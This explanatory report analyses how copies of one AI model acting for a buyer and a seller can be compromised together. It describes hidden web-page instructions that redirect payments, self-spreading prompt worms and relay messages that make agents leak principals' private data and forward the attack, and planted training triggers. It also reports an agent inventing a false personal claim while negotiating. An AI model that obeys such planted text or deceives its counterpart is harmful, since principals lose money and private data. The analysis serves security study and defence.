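# Shared adversarial vulnerabilities when both sides of a transaction run the same AI model

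## Two agents, one model: what the copies share

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, tools and permission to act for a person or organization, called its principal. People and firms have begun to let agents buy, sell and haggle for them. When both parties to a transaction use agents, each agent deals with the other side's agent, called its counterpart. The two agents often run the same underlying model, so they share its weaknesses as well as its abilities, and a text that manipulates one is likely to manipulate the other. If the same attack succeeds against both agents, the result is called joint compromise.

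In one sale of a folding bicycle, the buyer's and seller's agents were both Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The seller's agent described the bicycle as about ten years old and in need of some care, and asked for around $75. The buyer's agent, which had instructions to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, offered $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

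The sale comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026), which describes a week-long market the company ran among its staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what price, and their answers went into their agents' instructions. The agents then listed goods, made offers and closed deals in Slack without human involvement, though Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

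The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, which produced 782 deals in total. In two versions, every agent used Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. People exchanged their goods afterwards in only one version, an all-Opus one. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 and all had the same model on both sides.

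The Project Deal experiment is good evidence that a market of identical agents can work among colleagues, but it was not a security test and provides no data on what happens when someone tries to exploit such a market. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and the write-up mentions jailbreaking and prompt injection only as concerns for the future.

### What makes two agents copies

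A language model is a file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they determine how the model responds to its input. In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton explained that the company loads one unchanging file onto tens of thousands of identical servers. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog. Copies are running agents that use identical weights. Two strangers who each use an agent built on Opus 4.5 are therefore using copies. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are not copies, though both are called Claude. A firm that trains a model further on its own data changes the weights and so creates a different model.

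A copy's behavior depends on its context, which is all the text it has as input at a given moment. The context starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before the conversation begins. It also includes the messages, any documents or web pages the agent has opened, and the results its tools have returned. A tool is a function that the surrounding software lets the agent call, for example to search listings, send an offer or make a payment. The model uses the context to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the model repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens.

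The buyer's agent samples from p(next token | buyer's context, θ) and the seller's agent from p(next token | seller's context, θ), where θ is the model's weights. Both agents use the same function with different inputs. An attacker who gets the same text into both contexts is trying it on that function twice. Whether it works both times depends on how much the rest of each context and random sampling change the result.

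### What the two sides have in common

For the bicycle, the inventory looks like this:

| | Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| Safety training | What Opus 4.5 learned to refuse or distrust | The same | Yes |
| Reading habits | How Opus 4.5 tends to respond to a given wording | The same | Yes |
| Instructions | Find a bike, talk like a tired cowboy | Sell the bike | No |
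| Private information | What the buyer would pay | The least the seller would accept | No |
| Tools and permissions | Post, make offers, close deals | Post, make offers, close deals | Here yes, but in general no |
| Random draw | Its own | Its own | No |

Safety training and reading habits are both encoded in the weights, but they have their own rows because attacks target them.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that Claude may negotiate for one person against another agent, possibly "another instance of Claude". Claude should be courteous to that agent but does not have to follow its instructions, and it should treat any instruction it meets in a message or document as information rather than as a command. The document shapes the training of Anthropic's publicly available Claude models, so two copies of the same model learn these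 rules equally well or equally badly. It also has Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's decisions are more like policies than individual choices. In a same-model sale, both agents follow the same policy. One reason the document gives for caution is that a model's errors can be "duplicated across conversations".

Reading habits are less familiar. They are the regular ways a model responds to wording, such as how far the first number in a conversation pulls its later offers or how much weight it gives to a confident tone. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found a strong habit of this kind. Their agents worked out accurately what the other side valued, yet the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Other habits differ from model to model. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*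 (2026), two models faced an identical auction whose rules gave no bidder a reason to misstate what the item was worth to it. One model bid its true value almost every time, and the other hardly ever did.

Retraining can change a habit, which is further evidence that the habit is in the weights. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) pitted buyer agents against a seller that begged for a quick sale. The buyer model's budget-violation rate fell from 7.81 percent to 0.20 percent after reinforcement learning.

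In Project Deal, principals' own instructions made surprisingly little difference to outcomes. Some participants told their agents to lowball and bargain hard, but Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what people paid. Which model a person had mattered much more. The agents were certainly using their prompts, since the cowboy instruction changed every line its agent wrote. One friendly market is limited evidence, and Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform. Still, the result counts against assuming that a different system prompt makes a copy bargain differently enough to change the outcome.

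Two copies otherwise differ mostly in what their principals know. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buyer and seller agents both saw a product's retail price and features, but only the buyer's prompt contained the budget and only the seller's contained the wholesale cost. Each of the nine models played both roles against every model in the set, including itself. Even when both agents ran the same model, neither could see the other's prompt, because copies share no memory. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026) describes instances of a model as having "disjoint contexts".

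These differences give some protection, because a planted instruction can compromise both sides only if it applies to both roles. An instruction to pay the asking price can hurt a buyer but does not apply to a seller, whereas an instruction to use a new payment account could compromise both.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial phrasing

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent has been told never to reveal the lowest price the seller would accept. The buyer's side suggests acting out a scene about a bicycle sale, then asks what price the seller in the scene would secretly settle for. If the agent answers with the real figure, the jailbreak has worked. In Project Deal, Anthropic uses the word more narrowly to mean getting agents to reveal information they should keep private, which also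 covers this example.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its principal. The description of the bicycle might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to skip the haggling and accept the listed price. The buyer didn't write that line, but it sits in the same context as the buyer's real instructions. The counterpart can also plant instructions in its own messages. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested this with 17 models, which followed them in 5 to 57 percent of the episodes in which the instructions arrived. The benchmark also used pretexts to draw out confidential facts or limits, and these worked in 2 to 56 percent of the episodes that tried them. The best overall performer was Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a fairly small open model, so these ranges can't be taken as rates for the flagship models of late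 2026. They do show that the choice of model can change the risk about tenfold or more.

Adversarial phrasing sways a model without giving it any instruction. For example, the seller's side writes that a respected expert admired the bicycle, that two other buyers are on their way and that the family is sad to see it go, and the buyer's agent raises its next offer. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, researchers at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction between commands hidden in web pages and "semantic manipulation", where emotional or authoritative-sounding content skews an agent's reasoning.

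Adversarial phrasing is hard to distinguish from ordinary salesmanship. The cowboy who told the seller's agent that he had walked until his boots had holes in them was exaggerating to get a discount. Phrasing becomes adversarial when someone chooses it for its known effect on the model rather than for what it says about the bicycle. It is also the hardest of the three to write a rule against, because a rule that bars agents from obeying strangers does not cover a message that contains no order.

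### Mistakes, collusion and better bargaining

Transactions between agents can go wrong without any attacker. One Project Deal participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog falsely claimed to have just moved house. Zhu and colleagues saw buyers' agents exceed their budgets and sellers' agents sell below cost. Sometimes both sides lose. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, agents closed 98.4 percent of deals when the buyer opened, but took almost three rounds where an ideal reasoner needed one. After the cost of delay, they kept only about two-thirds of the available value.

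Two copies of a model may well make the same mistake because their weights are identical. Nobody controls when ordinary mistakes occur, but an attacker exploiting a shared adversarial weakness chooses the text that triggers the failure. The attacker can search for wording that works and save it for a transaction with enough money to be worth stealing.

Joint compromise requires no coordination, unlike collusion, in which agents work together, for example to keep prices high. Two agents can bargain hard over the price while both follow the same planted instruction about where to send the money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, also treats collusion separately from messages that exploit a model's biases in a negotiation.

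Similar habits could lead related models to close more deals with each other without any plan to collude, because an agent may find an offer easier to accept when it would have made much the same offer itself. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that models generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series, with GPT-4o mini the exception. This finding can look like collusion, as can a remark in Project Deal, where a seller's agent expressed delight that its ping-pong balls were going to "a fellow Claude".

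One side can also lose simply because its agent is less skilled. In Project Deal, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The people with the weaker agent did not notice, and rated their deals just as fair. This harms them, but the other principal gains what they lose, and nobody has subverted either agent.

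Putting the same model on both sides removes this gap in skill. Zhu and colleagues used a strong model facing a strong model as their baseline for a fair negotiation. This arrangement looks fairest to an economist, but it also ensures that both sides share any weakness the model has.

### How both sides end up on the same model

The simplest way for both sides to end up with the same model is for a marketplace to supply everyone's agent, as Anthropic did for its staff. Otherwise the likelihood depends on market share, and the market is concentrated. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT at around 79 percent of the market in March 2026, Google's Gemini at 12 percent and Claude below 1 percent. If two private individuals picked their assistants independently in those proportions, they would choose the same one about 64 percent of the time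 (0.79² + 0.12²).

OpenAI's lead is smaller among businesses. The venture capital firm a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that 78 percent of the technology chiefs it surveyed at 100 large companies had OpenAI models in production and 44 percent had Anthropic's, with OpenAI taking about 56 percent of spending. The firm is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out. A larger survey of about 500 respondents, which SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now?* reports second-hand, found a narrower gap by March 2026, with 56 percent of firms using OpenAI, 48 percent Claude and 40 percent Gemini. These figures total more than 100 percent because many firms use several vendors, as EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* also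 describes. For a private buyer facing a company, multiplying ChatGPT's 79 percent by OpenAI's 56 percent of business spending gives a rough 44 percent chance that both sides use OpenAI.

All of these numbers overstate how often two agents run the same model, because they are counted by vendor, and a vendor sells several models at once and keeps replacing them. They are also based on chat users and software budgets, which may be a poor guide to who runs the agents that buy and sell.

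## How one attack reaches both sides of a deal

Suppose a buyer and a seller use copies of the same AI agent to trade a used laptop for $600, and an attacker wants the money sent to its own account. In an honest sale, the seller's agent names the seller's account, the buyer's agent pays into it, and the seller's agent releases the laptop for delivery once the money arrives. The attacker needs the buyer's agent to pay the attacker's account instead. It also wants the seller's agent to accept that payment as valid, because otherwise the seller's agent will soon ask where the money is.

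An attacker can reach both agents by planting text on a page that both of them read, by compromising one agent so that its messages carry the attack to the other, or by exploiting a weakness that someone planted in the model during training.

### A page that both agents read

Strangers who trade with each other tend to rely on the same documents. Suppose both agents open a free bill-of-sale template on a website the attacker owns. A person would see an ordinary contract, but the page's code also contains a hidden passage, addressed to any AI agent handling a sale, that presents the attacker's account as a clearing account for all payments under the contract. The attacker has to control this one page and get it high enough in the search results for agents to find it. The attacker does not need access to either agent or even to know that this sale is taking place.

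Each agent has the contract and the hidden passage in its context, next to its own principal's instructions. Neither can see what the other has read, and nothing suspicious passes between them. If both obey the hidden passage, the seller's agent names the clearing account, which the buyer's agent already knows from the contract, and each agent's behavior seems to confirm the other's. The seller's agent then releases the laptop for a payment the seller will never receive. If only the buyer's agent obeys, the buyer loses $600 and the seller still has the laptop, but the fraud is discovered as soon as the seller's agent asks for the payment.

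Criminals are already trying this on single agents. In mid-2026 the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one site that poses as documentation for a Python library. According to the page, a certain error will go away once the agent buys a $3 license key. The instructions for buying the key are positioned off-screen, where people can't see them but software that reads the page's code can. Similar claims appear in the page's metadata for search engines, which some agents may give more weight than ordinary page text. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency gets a fake key. The same operator had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

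Zscaler tested the attack on 26 models by running each one in an agent with browsing and payment tools, inside a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four models paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. Zscaler gives one verdict per model, so the result is a count of vulnerable models, not an attack success rate. All four are older than the flagship models of late 2026.

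It is unclear whether any agent outside the sandbox has paid. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident entry from July, mentions financial losses, but Zscaler reports only that the attacker's wallet had received payments, all larger than the site asks for and possibly from earlier attacks. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low prices may be deliberate, since $1 to $5 stays under a typical agent's spending limit. The laptop attacker would not need to keep the sum low, because both principals expect a payment of $600 and a spending limit would not catch the wrong destination.

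Zscaler tested one agent at a time, and its fake library has no seller's agent to deceive. To work on a two-sided deal, the trick needs wording that applies to both roles, such as the wording about the clearing account. If the laptop's buyer and seller both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, both would rely on one of the four models that paid.

Even so, two copies that read the same poisoned page can reach different conclusions, depending on what else is in their context. Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and used hidden text to present itself as the official address. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. When the context also included the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models was fooled. In the laptop sale, the seller's agent may well have a similar reference, because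 its instructions can include the seller's real account number. The buyer's agent has nothing to compare the clearing account with, so the seller's agent should be harder to fool even though both have the same weights.

### An agent that passes the attack on

The attacker could also reach one agent through the other. It poses as another interested buyer and sends the seller's agent a message with a hidden prompt injection. (The real buyer could attack the seller's agent in the same way, but here both principals are honest.) The attacker needs to control only that one message. The buyer's agent sees only what the seller's agent writes, which comes from the party it expects to hear from.

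The attack can work without any injection reaching the buyer's side. Once the seller's agent gives out the attacker's account as the seller's own, the buyer's agent will probably pay, since payees normally say where to send the money. The buyer's agent could have believed this false statement whatever model it ran on. The seller will have trouble asking for the money again because its own agent supplied the account number.

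To compromise both agents, an attack must also get the seller's agent to pass on the planted instruction and the buyer's agent to obey it, for example by skipping a check that its principal requires for new payees. Shared weights matter at this step because the text reaching the buyer's agent has just worked on another copy of the same model.

Since early 2024, researchers have studied text that gets AI systems to pass it on. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) attacked email assistants with a worm called Morris II. The assistants store incoming mail and look up old messages when they write new ones. A poisoned email contains a jailbreak, a harmful task such as adding private data to the reply, and an instruction to reproduce the text in the output. When an assistant looks up the email to write a reply, the reply carries the same text to the next person's assistant,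 which also stores it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an updated test of Morris II on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Nobody had to click on anything, but the software had to store, retrieve and process the poisoned email automatically. This test is closer to a laptop sale than many later ones because email assistants serve different people who may have no common project. *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari (2024), extended the idea to groups of cooperating agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, credit it as the first demonstration that malicious prompts can copy themselves from agent to agent.

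*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the early studies, simulated up to one million agents that all ran LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can process images. Their prompts gave them different names, genders and personalities. In every round the software paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair picked an image from its memory and asked the other about it. The second agent answered and stored the image. Gu and colleagues put one specially altered image into one agent's memory, and after 27 to 31 rounds nearly all the agents were producing harmful output.

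That image had to make the questioner ask something harmful and the answerer reply harmfully, whatever conversations either had had before. This is close to a definition of joint compromise, because a single input had to work in both roles, on two copies of the same model with different contexts.

Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an image spreads. Let c be the share of agents that carry it, β the chance that a questioner carrying it passes it to a partner without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, as newer images push it out of memory. Then

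dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term represents new carriers. There is one pair for every two agents, and a pair can produce a new carrier only if the questioner has the image and the answerer does not, which has probability c(1 − c). The second term represents carriers that lose the image. If β is greater than 2γ, the image spreads until a share of 1 − 2γ/β of agents carries it. Otherwise it dies out. Growth is exponential at first, so a large population offers little protection. With perfect transmission and no losses, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds (2 × ln 1000) than reaching a million.

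A laptop sale involves only two agents, so an attack has to pass between agents just once, and β is the only parameter that matters. An attack that spreads too rarely to sustain an epidemic could still cheat many buyers.

#### Microsoft's live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes the most realistic test, which took place on an internal Microsoft platform where more than 100 agents, each tied to a human principal, had been active for weeks. The agents posted in forums, sent direct messages, held currency in wallets and traded goods in a marketplace. A tester sent one message to one agent, presenting it as a relay game. In it, the tester asked for private data from the principal's wallet and told the agent to forward the instructions to another agent of its choice.

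All six agents in the test group disclosed their principals' data, picked a new target and forwarded the message as instructed. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. The attack lasted more than twelve minutes in total and used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for.

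These agents worked for different people, as the agents in a sale do. Their principals were colleagues, but that matters less than the fact that nobody had told the agents to work as a team. The test can't show whether shared weights helped the message spread, because the platform ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models, and Microsoft Research does not report which of them the six agents used.

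In another test on the platform, the attacker gave one agent the job of helping a second agent settle in. The first agent questioned the second and passed the answers back, including a disability accommodation, a medical schedule and the name of a pharmacy. It wrote its own, friendlier request instead of forwarding the attacker's message, and expanded it into a questionnaire, so nothing in the text pointed to the attacker. Microsoft counts both the person whose data leaked and the person whose agent did the attacker's work without their knowledge as victims.

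A seller's agent could rewrite the laptop attack in the same way. It would politely give the new account details with a plausible reason, so a buyer's filter that looked for known attack wording would miss it. Shared weights also matter less after the rewriting, because the buyer's agent never reads the text that worked on the other copy of the model.

Some of the agents became more careful over time. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Agents in a one-off sale between strangers have no forum where they could share such a warning.

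#### How much depends on the model and the setting

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, looked more closely at what makes text spread. Pairs of agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their contexts, keeping only the files on their computers. One of these files went directly into the agent's system prompt. The researchers used a language model to write candidate texts, kept the ones that spread best and had the model vary them further. Successful texts got agents to recruit the next agent and to plant an advertisement, tamper with a programming tool, delete files or run an unknown installation script.

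The first agent to carry the text passed it on in 61 percent of meetings. Later agents that had copied the text into their system prompt file passed it on in 55 percent, while those that had saved it elsewhere did so in 17 percent, mostly because they never brought it up. A buyer's agent that forgets everything after the laptop sale is therefore unlikely to spread a worm, but the buyer still loses the money in the first deal.

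Susceptibility depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these texts. Even when the researchers wrote one into its system prompt file, the agent deleted it and warned its partner. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, so general ability is not a good guide to resistance. In a market where every agent ran Sonnet 4.6, these texts would fail because all the agents would share its resistance.

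Only some system prompts protected agents. Giving agents a well-defined personality did not protect them, and one that talked like a pirate installed the script while staying in character. This fits the Project Deal finding that principals' instructions changed outcomes surprisingly little. But a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the spread almost completely, and it kept working when the researchers tried to evolve new texts against it. Two copies with the same weights can therefore behave in opposite ways if only one has the warning. The warning may be less effective against the laptop attack, because a change of bank details doesn't have to copy itself.

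Agents are also easier to infect when the setup presents the other agents as teammates, as many of the studies do. Infection rates dropped substantially when Papadopoulos and colleagues told the agents that they were talking on a social network. When the researchers built a local imitation of a real social network, where the text had to spread through public posts mixed with unrelated ones, their usual method produced no text that worked.

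Paul and Nandy tested a team of this type, with six agents that analyze financial documents together. Instructions planted in material from outside tools and documents worked in 43 percent of attempts, and instructions in messages from other agents worked in 31 percent. They ran every attack on three models and report the highest rate for each attack, so typical rates would be lower. The comparison still suggests that planted instructions are at least as dangerous in outside material as in messages from other agents.

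An agent may also accept an instruction from another agent in the same system that it would refuse from an outsider. The security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated such attacks on systems connected to Google, JPMorgan Chase and others, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. One agent picks up a planted instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carries it out because the request comes from inside the system. The laptop buyer's agent has less reason to trust the seller's agent, but it still has to rely on someone to tell it where to send the money.

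### A weakness planted in training

In the third route, the attacker slips material into the model's training data long before the sale. The model learns to accept whatever account number follows a particular phrase, called a trigger, and behaves normally until that phrase appears. To use the trigger on the laptop sale, the attacker must get it and an account number in front of both agents, perhaps in the product description. The phrase looks like a part number, so a filter has no suspicious instruction to find. As with the poisoned contract, the seller loses the laptop if both agents accept the account, and the buyer loses $600 if only the buyer's agent does. This attack also exposes everyone else who uses the model, which the poisoned contract does not.

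Every copy of the model has the trigger, because copying the weights copies whatever training put there. The open questions are whether an outsider can plant a trigger unnoticed and whether it works in two different contexts.

Research on subliminal learning gives some cause for concern about planted behavior. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes earlier work by Cloud and colleagues in which a model trained on random-looking number sequences from another model could pick up that model's undesirable traits. Somebody checking the training data would have seen harmless numbers. However, this is evidence that a general tendency can be planted, and a trigger that redirects payments is much more specific.

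Models also have associations that work like weak triggers although nobody planted them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for these in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They told it to favor each of the 1,000 three-digit numbers in turn and checked whether its other preferences changed. Telling it to favor 613, for instance, made it more likely to name the lion as its favorite animal.

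They then arranged six copies in a chain, with each agent talking to the next. The first agent's system prompt contained the number and an instruction to spread its love of that number. The researchers discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal by name, which were under 1 percent of the total. Afterwards, with the most effective number, the first agent named the lion about 66 times as often as it did with random numbers, and the sixth agent about 6 times as often. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for three of the ten animals. The harmful version of this effect, which the researchers call viral misalignment, was far weaker. In a chain of three agents, numbers chosen to make the model more or less truthful changed its average accuracy on a quiz by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points.

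Weckbecker and colleagues expect the effect to depend on shared weights. The link between a number and an animal is specific to a model, so an agent on a different model might come to favor 613 without favoring lions any more than before. They repeated some of the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but report no chain that mixes the two models, so their expectation is well founded but unconfirmed.

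The results also show limits to what an attacker gains from shared weights. All six agents were copies of the same model, yet the effect weakened along the chain because each agent received a different conversation and the later ones were further from the original prompt. An attacker also couldn't steal $600 this way, because a number that slightly increases an agent's preference for lions doesn't specify which account to pay. A planted trigger could be much stronger, since the attacker would choose what it does.

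### Spreading is not proof that shared weights matter

An attack that travels from agent to agent has shown that the agents pass it on. It may owe its success to identical weights, to the agents' willingness to help each other, or to a weakness that many models have. The studies differ in how far they can separate these explanations:

| Study | Relationship between agents | Models | Evidence on shared weights |
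|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Bitton and Nassi | Email assistants of different users | Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and LLaVA | The technique is not specific to one model |
| Gu and colleagues | Random chat partners | LLaVA-1.5 for all agents in the main simulation | One image works in both roles on one model |
| Microsoft Research | Agents of different principals | Several GPT models on the platform, unspecified for the six | None either way |
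| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Teammates, or agents that meet briefly | Several models, compared with each other | Susceptibility depends heavily on the model, but some texts work on more than one |
| Weckbecker and colleagues | Assistants in a chain | Qwen2.5-7B, with some results repeated on Llama-3.1-8B | The mechanism should be model-specific |

Silicon Republic's *New worm can propagate through generative AI, researchers warn* (2024) reports which models were tested with Morris II. The attack succeeded on three models, but the same prompt may not have worked on all of them. *Mind Viruses* has better evidence that one text can work on different models, since action texts evolved on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. A laptop buyer using Gemini 3 Flash would therefore not be safe merely because the seller used Haiku.

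Identical weights also don't guarantee identical behavior. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave GPT-4o 100 harmful tasks to carry out in a web browser. Working alone, it completed 10 percent. When one agent coordinated four specialists, all on the same model, the group completed 31 percent. The coordinator broke each task into small steps, such as clicking or filling in a field, and the specialists carried out steps that looked harmless on their own. Other arrangements lowered the figure, and a coordinator with a single executor completed 5 percent.

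The attacker in that study was a user with a harmful request, so the percentages don't directly measure the effect of planted text. But the same mechanism could easily appear in a sale. Suppose the buyer's firm has one agent that negotiates and another that only makes payments. The paying agent receives an amount and an account number, but none of the conversation that might have raised doubts. It could be much easier to fool than the seller's agent, even if both run the same model.

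To isolate the effect of shared weights, an experimenter would have to run the same attack on laptop sales between two copies of one model and between two different models, with the same instructions, tools and private information, and count how often both agents fail in the same sale. A worm's total number of victims doesn't show how often that happens.

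## How to calculate the chance that both agents fail together

Published security tests usually give an attack success rate for one model at a time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong prompt injection from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against Opus 4.5, the model from the Project Deal bicycle sale. If both agents in the laptop sale ran Opus 4.5, the chance that one attack compromises both could be as high as one in 21, rather than the one in 450 that comes from multiplying 4.7 percent by itself. The chance depends on how much attacks differ in strength, which an average success rate doesn't show.

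### From one agent to two

The same attack text, x, can work on one copy of the model and fail on the next because the software draws each token at random. Each text therefore has a success probability, p(x), which a tester can estimate by giving x to many fresh copies in the same situation and measuring the share that do what the attacker wants. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) estimated rates of this kind from 20 responses per prompt in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. The rates correlated at 0.984 between near-copies that differed only in the order of their later training examples.

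In the laptop sale, call the seller's agent A and the buyer's agent B, and let pA(x) and pB(x) be the probabilities that text x makes each one fail. The agents read the text in separate contexts and make separate random draws, so for a given text, A's failure doesn't make B's any more or less likely. The chance that both fail is therefore pA(x) × pB(x).

The principals don't know in advance which text their agents will meet. Suppose it comes at random from a large collection of attacks, and write E[ ] for the average over that collection. The chance of joint compromise is then E[pA pB], the average of the products. Statisticians call the difference between this and the product of the averages the covariance, so

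E[pA pB] = E[pA] E[pB] + Cov(pA, pB)

The first term on the right is the product of the two agents' separate failure rates, which equals the chance that both fail only if the covariance is zero. The covariance raises that chance if the texts that work well against A also tend to work well against B, and lowers it if they tend to work badly against B.

Now suppose that A and B are copies in equivalent situations, meaning that every text has the same chance of working on either one. Then pA(x) and pB(x) are the same number, p(x), and the covariance becomes the variance of p, a measure of how widely success probabilities are spread around their average:

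E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

A variance can't be negative. Two copies in equivalent situations therefore fail together at least as often as two independent agents with the same average rate. Dividing by E[p] gives the chance that B fails in the cases where A has failed:

P(B fails | A fails) = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

### Same average, different outcomes

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 attacks, 50 succeed 90 percent of the time and the other 950 never succeed. The average success rate is 4.5 percent (0.05 × 0.9), close to what Gray Swan measured for Opus 4.5. If a random attack from this collection reaches both copies, there is a 5 percent chance that it is one of the 50 that can succeed, in which case both copies fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.05 × 0.81, or 4.05 percent. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.045², or about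 0.2 percent. Out of 1,000 attacked sales, both agents would fail in about 40, compared with about two with independent failures.

If A fails, the text must be one of the 50 strong ones, so B also fails in 90 percent of those cases. The last formula gives the same result, since the variance is 0.0385 and 0.045 + 0.0385/0.045 is 0.9.

In a different collection, each of the 1,000 attacks succeeds 4.5 percent of the time. The variance in success rates is zero, so both copies fail together 0.2 percent of the time, as independence predicts. If A fails, B's chance of failing is still 4.5 percent. The two agents are still vulnerable to the same texts, but sharing weights doesn't raise the chance that they fail together.

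Other collections with the same average fall in between or go slightly further:

| Collection of attacks | Average success rate | Both agents fall | B falls when A has fallen | At least one falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 4.5% of the time | 4.5% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| 10% succeed 45% of the time, the rest never | 4.5% | 2.0% | 45% | 7.0% |
| 5% succeed 90% of the time, the rest never | 4.5% | 4.05% | 90% | 4.95% |
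| 4.5% always succeed, the rest never | 4.5% | 4.5% | 100% | 4.5% |

The correlation comes from attacks differing in strength. Shared weights matter because they make the same attacks strong against both agents.

The bottom row shows the highest possible chance that two copies fail together when their average failure rate is 4.5 percent. They would reach it if the software always picked the most likely token and their contexts were identical, because each attack text would then either always work or never work.

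In the last column, the chance that at least one agent fails goes down as the correlation goes up. Shared weights don't change the risk to the buyer's agent, which is 4.5 percent in every row, but they concentrate the failures in fewer sales. This makes fraud in the laptop sale harder to detect, because a compromised buyer's agent is less often dealing with a seller's agent that will ask for the money.

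Language models seem to find some inputs much harder than others. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model observing the same teammate in the card game Hanabi were all wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Those were ordinary mistakes, and an attacker's texts could vary more or less in difficulty than Hanabi positions do.

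### An old problem in reliability engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A plant with two pumps is much safer than a plant with one if the pumps break down for unrelated reasons, but not if a single flood can stop both. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". When one strong text compromises both agents, that is a common-cause failure, and its causes are the text and the weakness the agents share.

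In the 1970s and 1980s, people hoped that separate teams could write several versions of a program to the same specification, and that a majority vote would hide any one version's errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this helps less than expected. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. Even if the teams work independently, the chance that two of their programs both fail on a random input is the average difficulty squared plus the variance of the difficulty. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard (apart from inputs that never come up).

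Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another 60 percent. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25. This happens because the coins share a condition that makes tails more or less likely, even though neither coin affects the other.

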